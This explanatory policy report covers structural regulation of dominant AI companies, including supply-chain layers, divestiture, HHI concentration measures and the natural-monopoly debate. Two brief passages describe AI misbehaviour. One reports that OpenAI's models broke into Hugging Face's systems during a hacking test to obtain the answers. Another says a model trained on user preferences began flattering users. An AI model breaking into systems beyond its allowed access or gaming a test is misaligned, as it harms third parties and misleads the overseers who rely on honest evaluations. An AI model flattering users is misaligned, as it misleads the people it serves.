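# Structural regulation and government oversight of dominant AI companies

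## What structural regulation of AI companies means

Structural regulation uses law to determine what a company may own and which lines of business it may run. In artificial intelligence, it concerns the few companies that supply the chips, cloud services and models on which most AI products depend. Officials examining one of these companies have to consider both that it is very large and that its products may be dangerous. The government can ask the company for information, impose conditions on how it operates, or change what it owns, including by breaking it up.

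Bills in the US Congress cover that whole range. Representative Don Beyer's House bill, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026), would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law, set rules on what developers must publish about their training data and algorithms. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a new frontier model at least 21 days before release. An executive order already provides for government testing before release, but participation is voluntary, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest with a draft Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would separate AI businesses from every other kind of business.

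Ownership rules like these are much older than computing. Congress separated railroads from coal mines in 1906 and banks from securities dealing in 1933, and *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes such separations as common in the United States until the 1970s. A railroad that owns a mine has a motive to charge rival mines more than its own for carrying coal, or to deliver their coal late. Some AI companies are now in a similar position because they supply firms they also compete with.

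### The four layers of the AI supply chain

A person who types a question into ChatGPT relies on four industries. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Sitaraman and Narechania, describes how this worked in the product's early days. ChatGPT, an application, sent the question to a model, GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure relied on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

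Nvidia is still the main company at the chip layer, and it reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in late October 2026. Its rivals in graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, are Intel and AMD, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Chip production depends on a few companies too. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, sells the machines that print the smallest circuits.

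Cloud companies rent out computing power from their data centres. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google lead, with about three-fifths of world spending between them, followed by Oracle and Alibaba. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX did so by buying xAI, the developer of the Grok model. Anthropic is best known for its Claude models, and its entry is a sign of how quickly these companies move into each other's layers.

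At the model layer, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. A competitive model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so most application developers pay for access to someone else's. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and finds that companies hold a place among the best models for the price for only a few months at a time. Both accounts can be right, because three companies may take most of the money while many others stand ready to take their customers. Measurement is needed to determine how much power that leaves the three.

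Applications are the products people use. Some come from the model builders (ChatGPT, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code), and others from companies that have no leading model of their own and must pay for access to one. The boundary between application and model is easy to miss because a chatbot looks like one product. *AI Neutrality* (2026) distinguishes ChatGPT, the application, from GPT, the model underneath, and notes that OpenAI also sells outside developers access to the model. This boundary is one of the places where a government could separate a company's businesses.

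Gambacorta and Shreeti's *The AI Supply Chain* lists five layers because it counts training data separately, whereas Sitaraman and Narechania include data in the model layer.

Google spans all four layers. It designs TPU chips, runs the third-largest cloud, builds the Gemini models and puts Gemini into Gmail, Maps, YouTube and its search engine. A start-up with an AI email assistant may therefore rent Google's computers and pay for its model while competing with Gmail.

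### Remedies that change conduct and remedies that change ownership

In competition law, a "remedy" is what a court or agency orders after finding a violation. A legislature can impose the same measures without a court case. The two main kinds are behavioural remedies, which change how a company acts, and structural remedies, which change what it owns.

In 2025, reports surfaced that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, a coding tool that relied on Anthropic's Claude and competed with Claude Code. Anthropic then cut off Windsurf's access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that a rival was about to buy. Every major model provider has a policy that allows it to disconnect competing developers, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*.

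Ramzanali and Wheeler propose a behavioural remedy that would bar a model provider from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality of service, and from dropping a customer for competing with it. Anthropic would keep both Claude and Claude Code under this rule, whereas a structural remedy for the same problem would make it give up one of them.

The main argument for structural rules is that they are easier to enforce. As Sitaraman and Narechania argue, a company that runs a forbidden line of business has broken the rule, and nobody needs to monitor its behaviour. An equal-treatment rule, by contrast, needs a regulator who can tell whether a rival got slow service because of sabotage or congestion. But a structural remedy is hard to carry out at the start, when someone has to break up a working company. Two US judges have found Google to be an illegal monopolist, one in search and one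 in advertising technology, and neither broke it up. In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed two critics of the outcome. Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, blamed the judges' lack of courage. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton put more of the blame on the government's lawyers, who had no engineers ready to rebut Google's argument that its systems were almost impossible to separate.

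Three structural terms need keeping apart.

**Divestiture** is the forced sale or spin-off of a business or a shareholding. If a court ordered Amazon to divest AWS, Amazon would sell its AWS shares to new investors or distribute them to its own shareholders. The owners would exchange one asset for another. *How to Regulate the Cloud* cites business writers who think the owners might even gain, since investors tend to value conglomerates at less than the sum of their parts. Divestiture orders often forbid the two companies from sharing staff or directors afterwards, because those people could pass information between them. Divestiture can also apply to a minority stake. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. If such a ban covered existing holdings, Nvidia would have to sell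 its stakes.

**Vertical separation** is a rule or order that stops one company from owning businesses at two layers of the supply chain. Under the Vanderbilt paper's proposal, a company that rents out computing infrastructure, and the basic tools for building software on it, could not also own AI models, AI applications or other software that depends on that infrastructure. Google could keep Google Cloud or Gemini, but not both. Unlike a one-time divestiture, the rule would stay in force and prevent Google from later reacquiring the kind of business it gave up. The paper acknowledges that its exemption for private clouds leaves a gap, because a company such as Meta that builds data centres for its own use would remain integrated.

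**Horizontal breakup** divides one business into several that compete at the same layer. No AI business has yet been broken up this way. A court could, for example, split AWS into two competing cloud companies, each with some of the data centres and customers. Each company could still own models and favour them over its customers' models. Vertical separation would remove that conflict of interest by making AWS independent, but AWS would still be the largest cloud company in the world.

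### What a risk plan is

Remedies of this kind come from competition law and utility regulation. AI safety policy has produced a different tool, the risk plan, in which a developer sets out in writing how it will identify, test for and limit severe AI risks. These plans are called frontier AI frameworks in California and Safety and Security Frameworks in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

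Most such plans work by thresholds. The developer names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and commits to testing new models for it. It also sets out the safeguards it will put in place before releasing a model that crosses the threshold. Several jurisdictions now require the largest developers to publish a plan. Officials can then judge separately whether the plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Judging compliance calls for an independent audit, a check by an outside body with access to the evidence.

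A risk plan covers only a company's conduct, so a company could fully comply with a very good one and still own a business at every layer.

### Market power and severe risk

Governments have two distinct grounds for intervening, and public debate often runs them together under the heading of "Big Tech".

Market power is the ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing enough customers to make doing so unprofitable. Severe risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables very large-scale harm, through a weapon, a major cyberattack or a model that acts outside its developer's control. Hugging Face, a small company that runs a platform where developers share openly available models, happened to be involved in an example of each in 2026.

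In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for almost $13 billion, and the US Department of Justice began asking questions. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes the worry that Nvidia could gain control of a main channel for distributing AI models, or tie the developers who use it to Nvidia's chips and to CUDA, its proprietary software for programming them. Nvidia says the platform will continue to support other companies' hardware. Nvidia's finances lend the concern some support. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8 per cent in the latest quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). A margin that high is consistent with market power but does not prove it, since a company with a much better product can earn one too. The concern does not depend on any of the models on Hugging Face being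 dangerous.

Two months earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models, while taking a test of their hacking ability, had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers. Members of Congress from both parties responded with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their models down at short notice (Semafor, *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*). OpenAI's size played no part in the break-in. It happened during a test, and a developer with no customers could have caused it. Such a developer would have no market power, because buyers could go to one of dozens of others if it raised its prices.

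A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Dividing OpenAI into two competing companies could leave both with the same model, and a shutdown requirement would not have helped Windsurf. The two grounds for regulation sometimes overlap. Sitaraman and Narechania warn that if only one firm offers a foundation model, a fault in it could cause widespread errors, with possibly catastrophic results in an emergency. An official who makes this kind of argument has to show both the concentration and the danger.

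### The order of work

For an official who starts without a fixed view, the work falls into five steps.

1. Measure the market. Nobody can claim that a company has market power before settling what it sells, to whom, and what the buyers could use instead.
2. Identify the harm, including who suffers it and whether it comes from market power or from severe risk. Size alone does not count.
3. Obtain the company's risk plan and test it, against the evidence as well as on paper.
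4. Try lesser sanctions, such as fines, binding conditions or an equal-treatment rule.
5. Consider a breakup if those have failed, or if there is good reason to think they cannot work.

Each step in the sequence is more expensive and harder to reverse than the one before. Not every case needs all five. The third is of little use in a case purely about competition, such as the Hugging Face purchase, and a regulator dealing with a reckless start-up can skip the first.

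Some writers reject this order and want structural rules first. Sitaraman and Narechania favour rules that shape a market before harm appears, and the AI Now Institute asks for bright-line prohibitions for the same reason. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep pace with technology markets. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, but that concentration may be entrenched and hard to undo if regulators wait.

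The Sanders bill is the clearest example of structural regulation that doesn't require the FTC to find harm first. It would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, which includes data centres, chips, large models and advanced robotics. Within 90 days, the FTC would have to make each of these companies give up all its other businesses, along with its shares in, and loans to, companies outside AI. The bill would not separate the layers of AI from each other. Google would have to separate Gemini from Gmail, but the new AI company could still own chips, data centres and models, and so could still compete with the model developers that rent its computers.

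## Measuring how concentrated the AI industry is

To work out a company's market share, an official first has to decide which products belong in the market, and in AI that choice often determines how large the share is.

### Defining the market

Competition agencies define markets using the hypothetical monopolist test. They suppose that one company controls a group of products. If that company could profitably raise the price by a small but lasting amount, usually 5 per cent, the group counts as a market. If too many buyers would switch to other products for the increase to be profitable, the agency adds those products to the group and repeats the test.

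Most people use consumer chatbots for free, so it is hard to test how they would respond to a price rise. An agency can instead ask how they would respond to worse terms, such as more advertising or tighter limits on use. It must also decide whether a search engine that writes answers counts as a chatbot. Ramzanali and Thayer, who filed a brief in favour of tougher remedies in the Google search case, report that over 43 per cent of Google searches returned an AI-written summary in May 2026. If those summaries compete with ChatGPT, Google's position is much stronger than it appears from Gemini's user numbers. The overlap between search and chatbots can also help Google in court. Judge Amit Mehta's central reasons for not breaking the company up included the possibility that chatbots might take business from its search engine.

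Businesses that build on someone else's model usually reach it through an API, which lets one program use another, and pay by the amount of text processed. Their response to a price increase can therefore be tested, but their needs differ. A company that sorts customer emails can use last year's model, while a company that sells a coding agent may need the best one available. If the price of the newest models rose by 5 per cent, the coding company would pay the increase while the email company switched to an older model. The newest models may therefore be a separate market.

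Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, belong to two layers of the industry. A company like Windsurf competes with Anthropic in the market for coding tools but is its customer in the market for models.

Open-weight models are the hardest to account for when measuring concentration. Their developers, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta, publish the trained models for anyone to download and run. Businesses that use them this way may pay the developer nothing, so the models hardly appear in revenue figures. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that these models should be counted as part of the market, and much of their case against intervention depends on including them.

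### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Once the market has a boundary, the usual summary of its concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a company with 40 per cent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the score as one with 10 per cent.

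If four companies have market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a court then splits the largest into two companies with 25 and 15 per cent, they contribute 625 + 225 = 850 instead of 1,600, and the HHI falls to 2,250.

Under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and the FTC issued in 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this market is still highly concentrated after the breakup. Even dividing the largest company into four equal parts would lower the index to exactly 1,800. The calculation assumes that customers stay with the part they are assigned to, but some may leave.

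The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged company over 30 per cent of the market. The 2010 guidelines set the HHI thresholds higher, at a level of 2,500 and a rise of 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The market in the example would have fallen below the 2,500 threshold after the split. The Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines. The Global Legal Post's *United States* (2026), a guide to merger control published in July, describes them as still in use, although the agencies have left open the possibility of revising them.

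These thresholds apply to mergers. No HHI score makes an existing company unlawful or obliges a court to divide it.

### Shares at each layer

Nvidia supplies more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026). The group estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, then converts them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Most of these estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Confidence is highest for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and lowest for Amazon.

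Nvidia's 60 per cent share alone puts the HHI at 3,600, and that share may understate its position. Most of the remaining computing power comes from Google and Amazon, which have designed chips largely for their own data centres. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Until 2026, outsiders could rent TPUs but not buy them. If the market is limited to chips that customers can buy, leaving out the TPUs would raise Nvidia's share to roughly 75 per cent.

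Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive three-fifths of world spending on cloud computing, but this share is a poor guide to concentration in AI because it includes spending on file storage and ordinary websites. A combined share is also not enough to calculate an HHI. Three companies with 20 per cent each add 1,200 points to the index, while companies with 40, 10 and 10 per cent add 1,800.

Ownership of AI chips is a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates each company's chip purchases from its accounts, its capital spending and what is known of its data centres. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total and the combined share of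 Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Meta and Google keep much of their capacity for themselves, so ownership shares do not show how much computing power each company supplies to others.

Ramzanali and Thayer cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 per cent of API revenue from business access to models as of December 2025, with Google at 21 per cent. They do not explain how the estimate was made. It is rough, but it sets a minimum for the HHI. Anthropic and OpenAI together have 67 per cent, and the sum of their squared shares is lowest if each has 33.5 per cent. That gives about 2,245 points, and Google adds 441, for a total of at least 2,685.

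Open-weight models could change this result. Suppose a fifth of all model use comes from businesses running such models on their own machines, and this use is divided among many developers. The three leaders' shares would each shrink by a fifth, and the minimum would fall to about 1,720, just under the threshold. An official who relies on API revenue therefore also needs an estimate of how much businesses use open-weight models.

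The newest figures for consumer chatbots are user counts. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users, and Google announced the same for Gemini five days later. These counts cannot be converted into market shares, because many people use both products and a person who asks one question a month counts as much as one who works with a chatbot all day. They do show that Google has gained on OpenAI. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found OpenAI clearly ahead in visits to chatbot websites in July 2023.

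The last measure is how much computing power each leading developer uses, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) starts from the electrical capacity that developers disclose and fills the gaps using financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. The table below also compares the results with the total computing power running worldwide at the time, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

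| Developer | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

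The intervals overlap so much that DeepMind may well have been ahead of OpenAI. The HHI is about 2,200 if only these five developers count, but the five contribute only about 330 points if all the world's AI computing power counts. The higher number is relevant to who can train a frontier model. Neither number helps much in deciding who could cut a developer off from computing power, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. To decide that, the official has to look at who owns the computing power.

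### Prices, switching and distribution

Market share can overstate a company's market power when customers can leave easily and understate it when they can't.

Falling prices are the most commonly cited evidence that AI companies lack market power. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to its o3 model, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5, released in August 2025. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign of fierce competition. They may be right, but a monopolist whose costs fall sharply will also cut its price, though by less. A company may also sell below cost to win customers it plans to charge more later, a possibility that Vipra and Korinek raised when most chatbots were free. To tell these explanations apart, an official needs to know what it costs the company to answer a query, and will probably have to demand the figure. The evidence is easier to interpret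 for chips, where Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent means that buyers pay around four times the direct cost of producing what they buy.

There is less evidence about whether customers switch between models. Vipra and Korinek doubted that a business built around one model could easily move to another if the price rose. Goldstein and Salib point out that people who like Claude for code and ChatGPT for mathematics may keep paying for both. The OECD found that companies keep a place among the best models for only a few months, which shows that customers often have a better model available but doesn't show whether they switch to it. Monthly spending records from a sample of large customers would help answer that question, especially around a price rise or a long outage.

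Google has an advantage because it can put Gemini into products people already use instead of waiting for them to switch. Ramzanali and Thayer also point to its arrangements with Apple. Google pays about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser, and the court allowed the payments to continue as long as the deal is not exclusive. In January 2026, the two companies announced that Gemini would power Apple's assistant, Siri.

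Google fell behind after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, even though it already had most of these products. It caught up only after it released a very good model, Gemini 3, in November 2025. Control of distribution seems to help a good model spread faster and a lead last longer, but there is little evidence that it can make up for a bad model.

### Shareholdings and supply deals

The HHI treats every company as independent, but many AI companies are not. Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion, and has the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026). Google is one of Anthropic's largest investors and one of its largest suppliers of computing power, while Google's Gemini competes with Anthropic's Claude. Amazon also has a stake in Anthropic, and the stake's rising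 value added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

Such a stake weakens the motive to compete. Suppose Google owned a tenth of Anthropic. If a customer left Gemini for Claude, Google would own a tenth of Anthropic's profit on that customer and might also earn money from the computing power Claude used. Google would still rather keep the customer, but it would lose less if the customer left.

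If Anthropic and OpenAI have equal shares of API revenue, treating Google and Anthropic as a single company raises the minimum HHI from 2,685 to about 4,090. The higher figure overstates concentration because Google does not control Anthropic, but the true level is probably between the two.

Internal documents can show how much influence an investor has. Emails from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI showed that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough. He favoured investing anyway, explaining that "my worst case scenario is having them ditch Azure for AWS". Sharma concludes that Microsoft was protecting its cloud business, and notes that its executives also weighed in on who should sit on OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023. The 2023 merger guidelines have a section on minority stakes of this kind.

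The deals also distort market shares. When a cloud company invests in a developer and the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, the investment comes back as revenue. Officials calculating cloud shares should count such sales separately. The contracts also change quickly. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated theirs in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers.

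Some of these ties restrain market power. Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures that Epoch AI uses in its ownership estimates, so losing one would hurt Nvidia. Google and Amazon are among the largest owners of Nvidia chips, and both can make more of their own chips if Nvidia charges too much. A start-up that needs a few thousand chips doesn't have this bargaining power.

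### The natural monopoly argument

If AI models are a natural monopoly, breaking up a model developer would be futile. An industry is a natural monopoly when one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Economists write the condition as C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity.

Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and one cent to answer a query. One company that answers 100 billion queries spends $2 billion, or two cents a query. Two companies that answer 50 billion each spend $3 billion between them, or three cents a query. Whichever company gets ahead can undercut the other. If a government split the winner, both halves would have to pay for training, and one would then drive out the other. Governments have traditionally left such a monopoly whole and regulated its prices and quality, as with a water company.

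Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the most capable models tend towards this condition. Computing power, data and specialist staff make a model expensive to create, but each further use costs little. The same model can plan a holiday or check computer code, so one developer can serve many industries for less than several specialists could. Users' conversations can also help to train the next model, but Vipra and Korinek considered this feedback "relatively minor" by comparison. They expected a few companies to lead, with intense competition among less advanced models.

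Tejas Narechania, who co-wrote *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, had made a similar case a year earlier in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. The earlier paper gave a larger role to feedback, in which the first application on the market collects data from real customers before any competitor can, uses it to improve, and so attracts more customers.

Goldstein and Salib reply that this literature is out of date because all of it came before DeepSeek's cheap open-weight models and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve a model. The literature includes a 2024 RAND study by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk that evaluated natural monopoly conditions among foundation models, the general-purpose models on which applications run. Goldstein and Salib give four arguments for their own view.

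Some argue that training costs are small compared with demand, citing perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run OpenAI's models, against 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, while each further gain at the frontier takes far more computing power than the last. They suggest that railways would not have been much of a monopoly either if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, and about a year and a half later DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million. They estimate that the best open-weight models lag the best models overall by about six months.

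Third, they argue that user data has lost much of its value. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good problems more than they need many users. When OpenAI relied too heavily on users' preferences in 2025, its model began to flatter them. Finally, they expect several companies to survive because customers have different tastes.

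The first of these points is the weakest, because staying at the frontier costs more than one training run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also reports that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training. That implies about $8 billion on research and training that year, before wages, or more than half of the revenue that Goldstein and Salib cite. A newcomer that wants to match OpenAI has to spend a similar amount every year. DeepSeek's $5 million figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out the research that made the cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that others can now copy the method without repeating the research.

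The same figures are also evidence against a natural monopoly. If half of OpenAI's computing power goes to answering users, the cost per query is significant. Based on the 2025 figures, a company with twice OpenAI's customers would spend about $24 billion, with $8 billion going to research and $16 billion to serving customers. Two companies of OpenAI's size would spend about $32 billion, a third more, because they would duplicate the research. That extra cost is a real disadvantage for a smaller company, but one with a better or different product could still compete.

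The two sides disagree less about user feedback than they seem to, since Vipra and Korinek never gave it much weight. User feedback could matter again where models learn from real work. Goldstein and Salib concede this, giving the example of a model that learns an electrician's trade by directing a human. Coding agents may be the first place to look for this effect, because an AI developer can often see whether the code its agent wrote ran.

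Three years on, no company has pulled far ahead of the others at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, which had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google has since caught up with OpenAI among consumers. This is closer to the few leaders that Vipra and Korinek forecast than to a single monopoly. Goldstein and Salib themselves count about four companies at the frontier, so the disagreement is about how many customers need the newest model. Three developers collect 88 per cent of API revenue, which would be odd if a free model six months behind were good enough for most businesses. Their share is high partly because free models bring in little revenue however widely people use them, but many businesses also evidently find the newer models, or the service that comes with them, worth paying for.

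Goldstein and Salib also argue that even if the leaders earn monopoly profits, those profits may be useful as long as they are brief. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to push them to improve but not so much that they cannot profit from success. Goldstein and Salib therefore recommend doing nothing for now, but their advice covers only models. They accept that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, and they do not address what happens when one company owns several of these layers.

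### Telling lasting power from a temporary lead

The argument for waiting depends on the lead being temporary, which an official can check. The following findings would help to decide it.

| Evidence | Suggests lasting power | Suggests a temporary lead |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | They hold steady while the cost of a query falls | They follow costs down, even for customers who need the best model |
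| Open-weight models | The gap widens, or customers ignore models that have caught up | The gap stays at a few months and customers move when it closes |
| Entry | Newcomers reach the frontier only with an incumbent's money or computing power | Newcomers get there with independent backing and a choice of suppliers |
| Customers | They stay after a rival offers something better for less | They move when their contracts end |
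| Distribution | The company gains users mainly where its product is the default | It gains as many where users choose for themselves |

No single row is enough to judge how concentrated the industry is. For example, prices at the model layer have fallen, but nearly every newcomer at the frontier has depended on an incumbent for money or computing power.

Nvidia comes closest to having lasting market power. It has a very high market share and a very high margin, and most of its customers cannot make their own chips. The best evidence against this would be large sales of Google's TPUs to outside companies, followed by a fall in Nvidia's margin.

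The model developers look more like a small group of strong rivals, none of which stays ahead for long. Google is the exception, because its power comes from search, phones and cloud computing and would survive a bad year for Gemini. Two developments could make the others' positions more durable. One is models learning to improve themselves, which Vipra and Korinek warned would give lasting advantages only to companies able to invest on an even larger scale. The other is a financial crash. Frontier developers are still losing money, so they can keep competing only while investors keep funding them. Wheeler warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. The most likely buyers would be the companies that already own the data centres.

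## Which harms of concentration could justify a breakup

A company can hold lasting market power without causing harm that a breakup would fix. Critics of the large AI companies make four main complaints: high prices and slow innovation, favouritism towards a company's own applications, services that all fail together, and political influence. An official has to look for evidence that each harm exists and that ownership causes it, because a breakup changes only ownership.

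### Higher prices and less innovation

A supplier with few rivals can charge more, especially if its customers cannot easily leave. In cloud computing, long contracts, fees for moving data out and incompatible systems make it hard to leave. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites profit margins of about 30 per cent at AWS and an estimate that fifty large software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own cloud systems. Both figures date from 2021 and cover cloud computing in general, so they are weak evidence about AI prices today.

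The worry about innovation is that a supplier will copy its customers' products. In 2019, Amazon launched a database service based on the open-source database MongoDB. Investors speak of a "kill zone" around a dominant company, where they will not fund start-ups because the company could copy or crush them. If AI had a kill zone, it should include coding tools, because model developers compete directly with start-ups there. Yet start-ups that make coding tools had raised $6.2 billion by August 2025, far more than those that generate images, video or music, according to figures in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026). The threat of copying may have reduced investment, but it has not kept investors away.

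High prices usually come from a lack of rivals at one layer. Barnett, a law professor who opposes early intervention, sets out the classic argument that a company with a monopoly over one product can already take its full profit through that product's price, so buying a business at the next layer would not let it take more. By the same logic, vertical separation would leave the price unchanged, or even raise it, since two separate companies would each add a profit margin. A horizontal breakup would have a better chance of lowering it. Vertical ownership is a likely cause of slow innovation if start-ups struggle to raise money only in fields where their supplier sells a rival product.

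### The effect on displaced workers

Expensive AI could also hurt the workers it replaces. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) show how in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, using a model of a small country with two sectors, neither of which exports. One sector, such as office services, can use AI, and the other, such as care work, can't. A single foreign company supplies the AI and charges each firm an access fee plus a fee for use. Each office firm adopts AI completely or not at all, and a firm that adopts it no longer needs unskilled workers.

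When the office firms adopt AI, their unskilled workers crowd into care work. Each extra worker there adds less than the one before, so wages fall. This can happen even if AI is cheap. If the supplier then raises its fees, office services become more expensive, fewer firms offer them, and more money leaves the country. The displaced workers pay higher prices out of lower wages, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm". In standard models, a higher price for a machine helps the workers it replaces, because firms go back to hiring some of them. Here, a small fee increase brings no jobs back, because AI is still cheaper than staff.

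The effect on the whole country is the product of three ratios:

W₁/W₀ = (c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀)

W is real income, c is the cost of producing one unit of office services, and Y is income relative to the price of care work. Subscript 0 means without AI, and subscript 1 means with AI. α is the share of spending that goes to office services, F is a fixed fee that each office firm pays at home, φ is the AI access fee, and σ measures how readily customers switch between firms. The first ratio measures the effect of cheaper production, the second measures the loss of variety as access fees keep firms out, and the third measures the change in income.

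Suppose α is one half and σ is 3. If AI halves the unit cost, with no access fee and no change in income, real income rises by 41 per cent. Now suppose that high fees limit the fall in unit cost to a fifth, that the access fee is a quarter of F, and that income drops by a tenth. The country ends up about 5 per cent poorer than it was without AI.

The supplier can't raise its fees without limit, because at some point a firm would do better to go back to hiring workers. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges right up to that point and uses both fees to do it. If a government caps only one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

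These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. The model has one AI supplier, whereas several developers compete today. In the model, AI is also imported, which fits a country with no AI industry, and perhaps one where the industry's profits reach few people, but fits the United States less well. The paper doesn't estimate how large the harm would be. Unskilled workers could even gain from a higher access fee if care work needs skilled and unskilled staff in nearly fixed proportions.

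Using US data, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that an AI company that wanted to keep the labour market stable should charge more than the profit-maximising price in the short run, especially if its AI may displace low-paid workers. This is compatible with the previous result if a high price protects workers while firms are deciding whether to adopt AI but hurts workers afterwards. Either way, a breakup would help displaced workers only if it created competing suppliers. Athey and Scott Morton recommend competition enforcement or regulation of both fees, along with helping displaced workers find productive jobs.

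### Favouring the provider's own applications

A developer that sells both a model and applications can charge rival applications more for the model, give its own products the newest version first, or cut a rival off, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. Microsoft threatened in 2023 to stop supplying search data to companies that used it to train their own AI models, according to press reports that Narechania and Sitaraman cite.

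Barnett accepts that conduct like this can harm competition, but only if it shuts out a rival at least as efficient as the company doing it. The standard example is from the 1990s, when Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and made near-exclusive deals with the main distributors, which left the rival browser maker Netscape with few ways to reach users.

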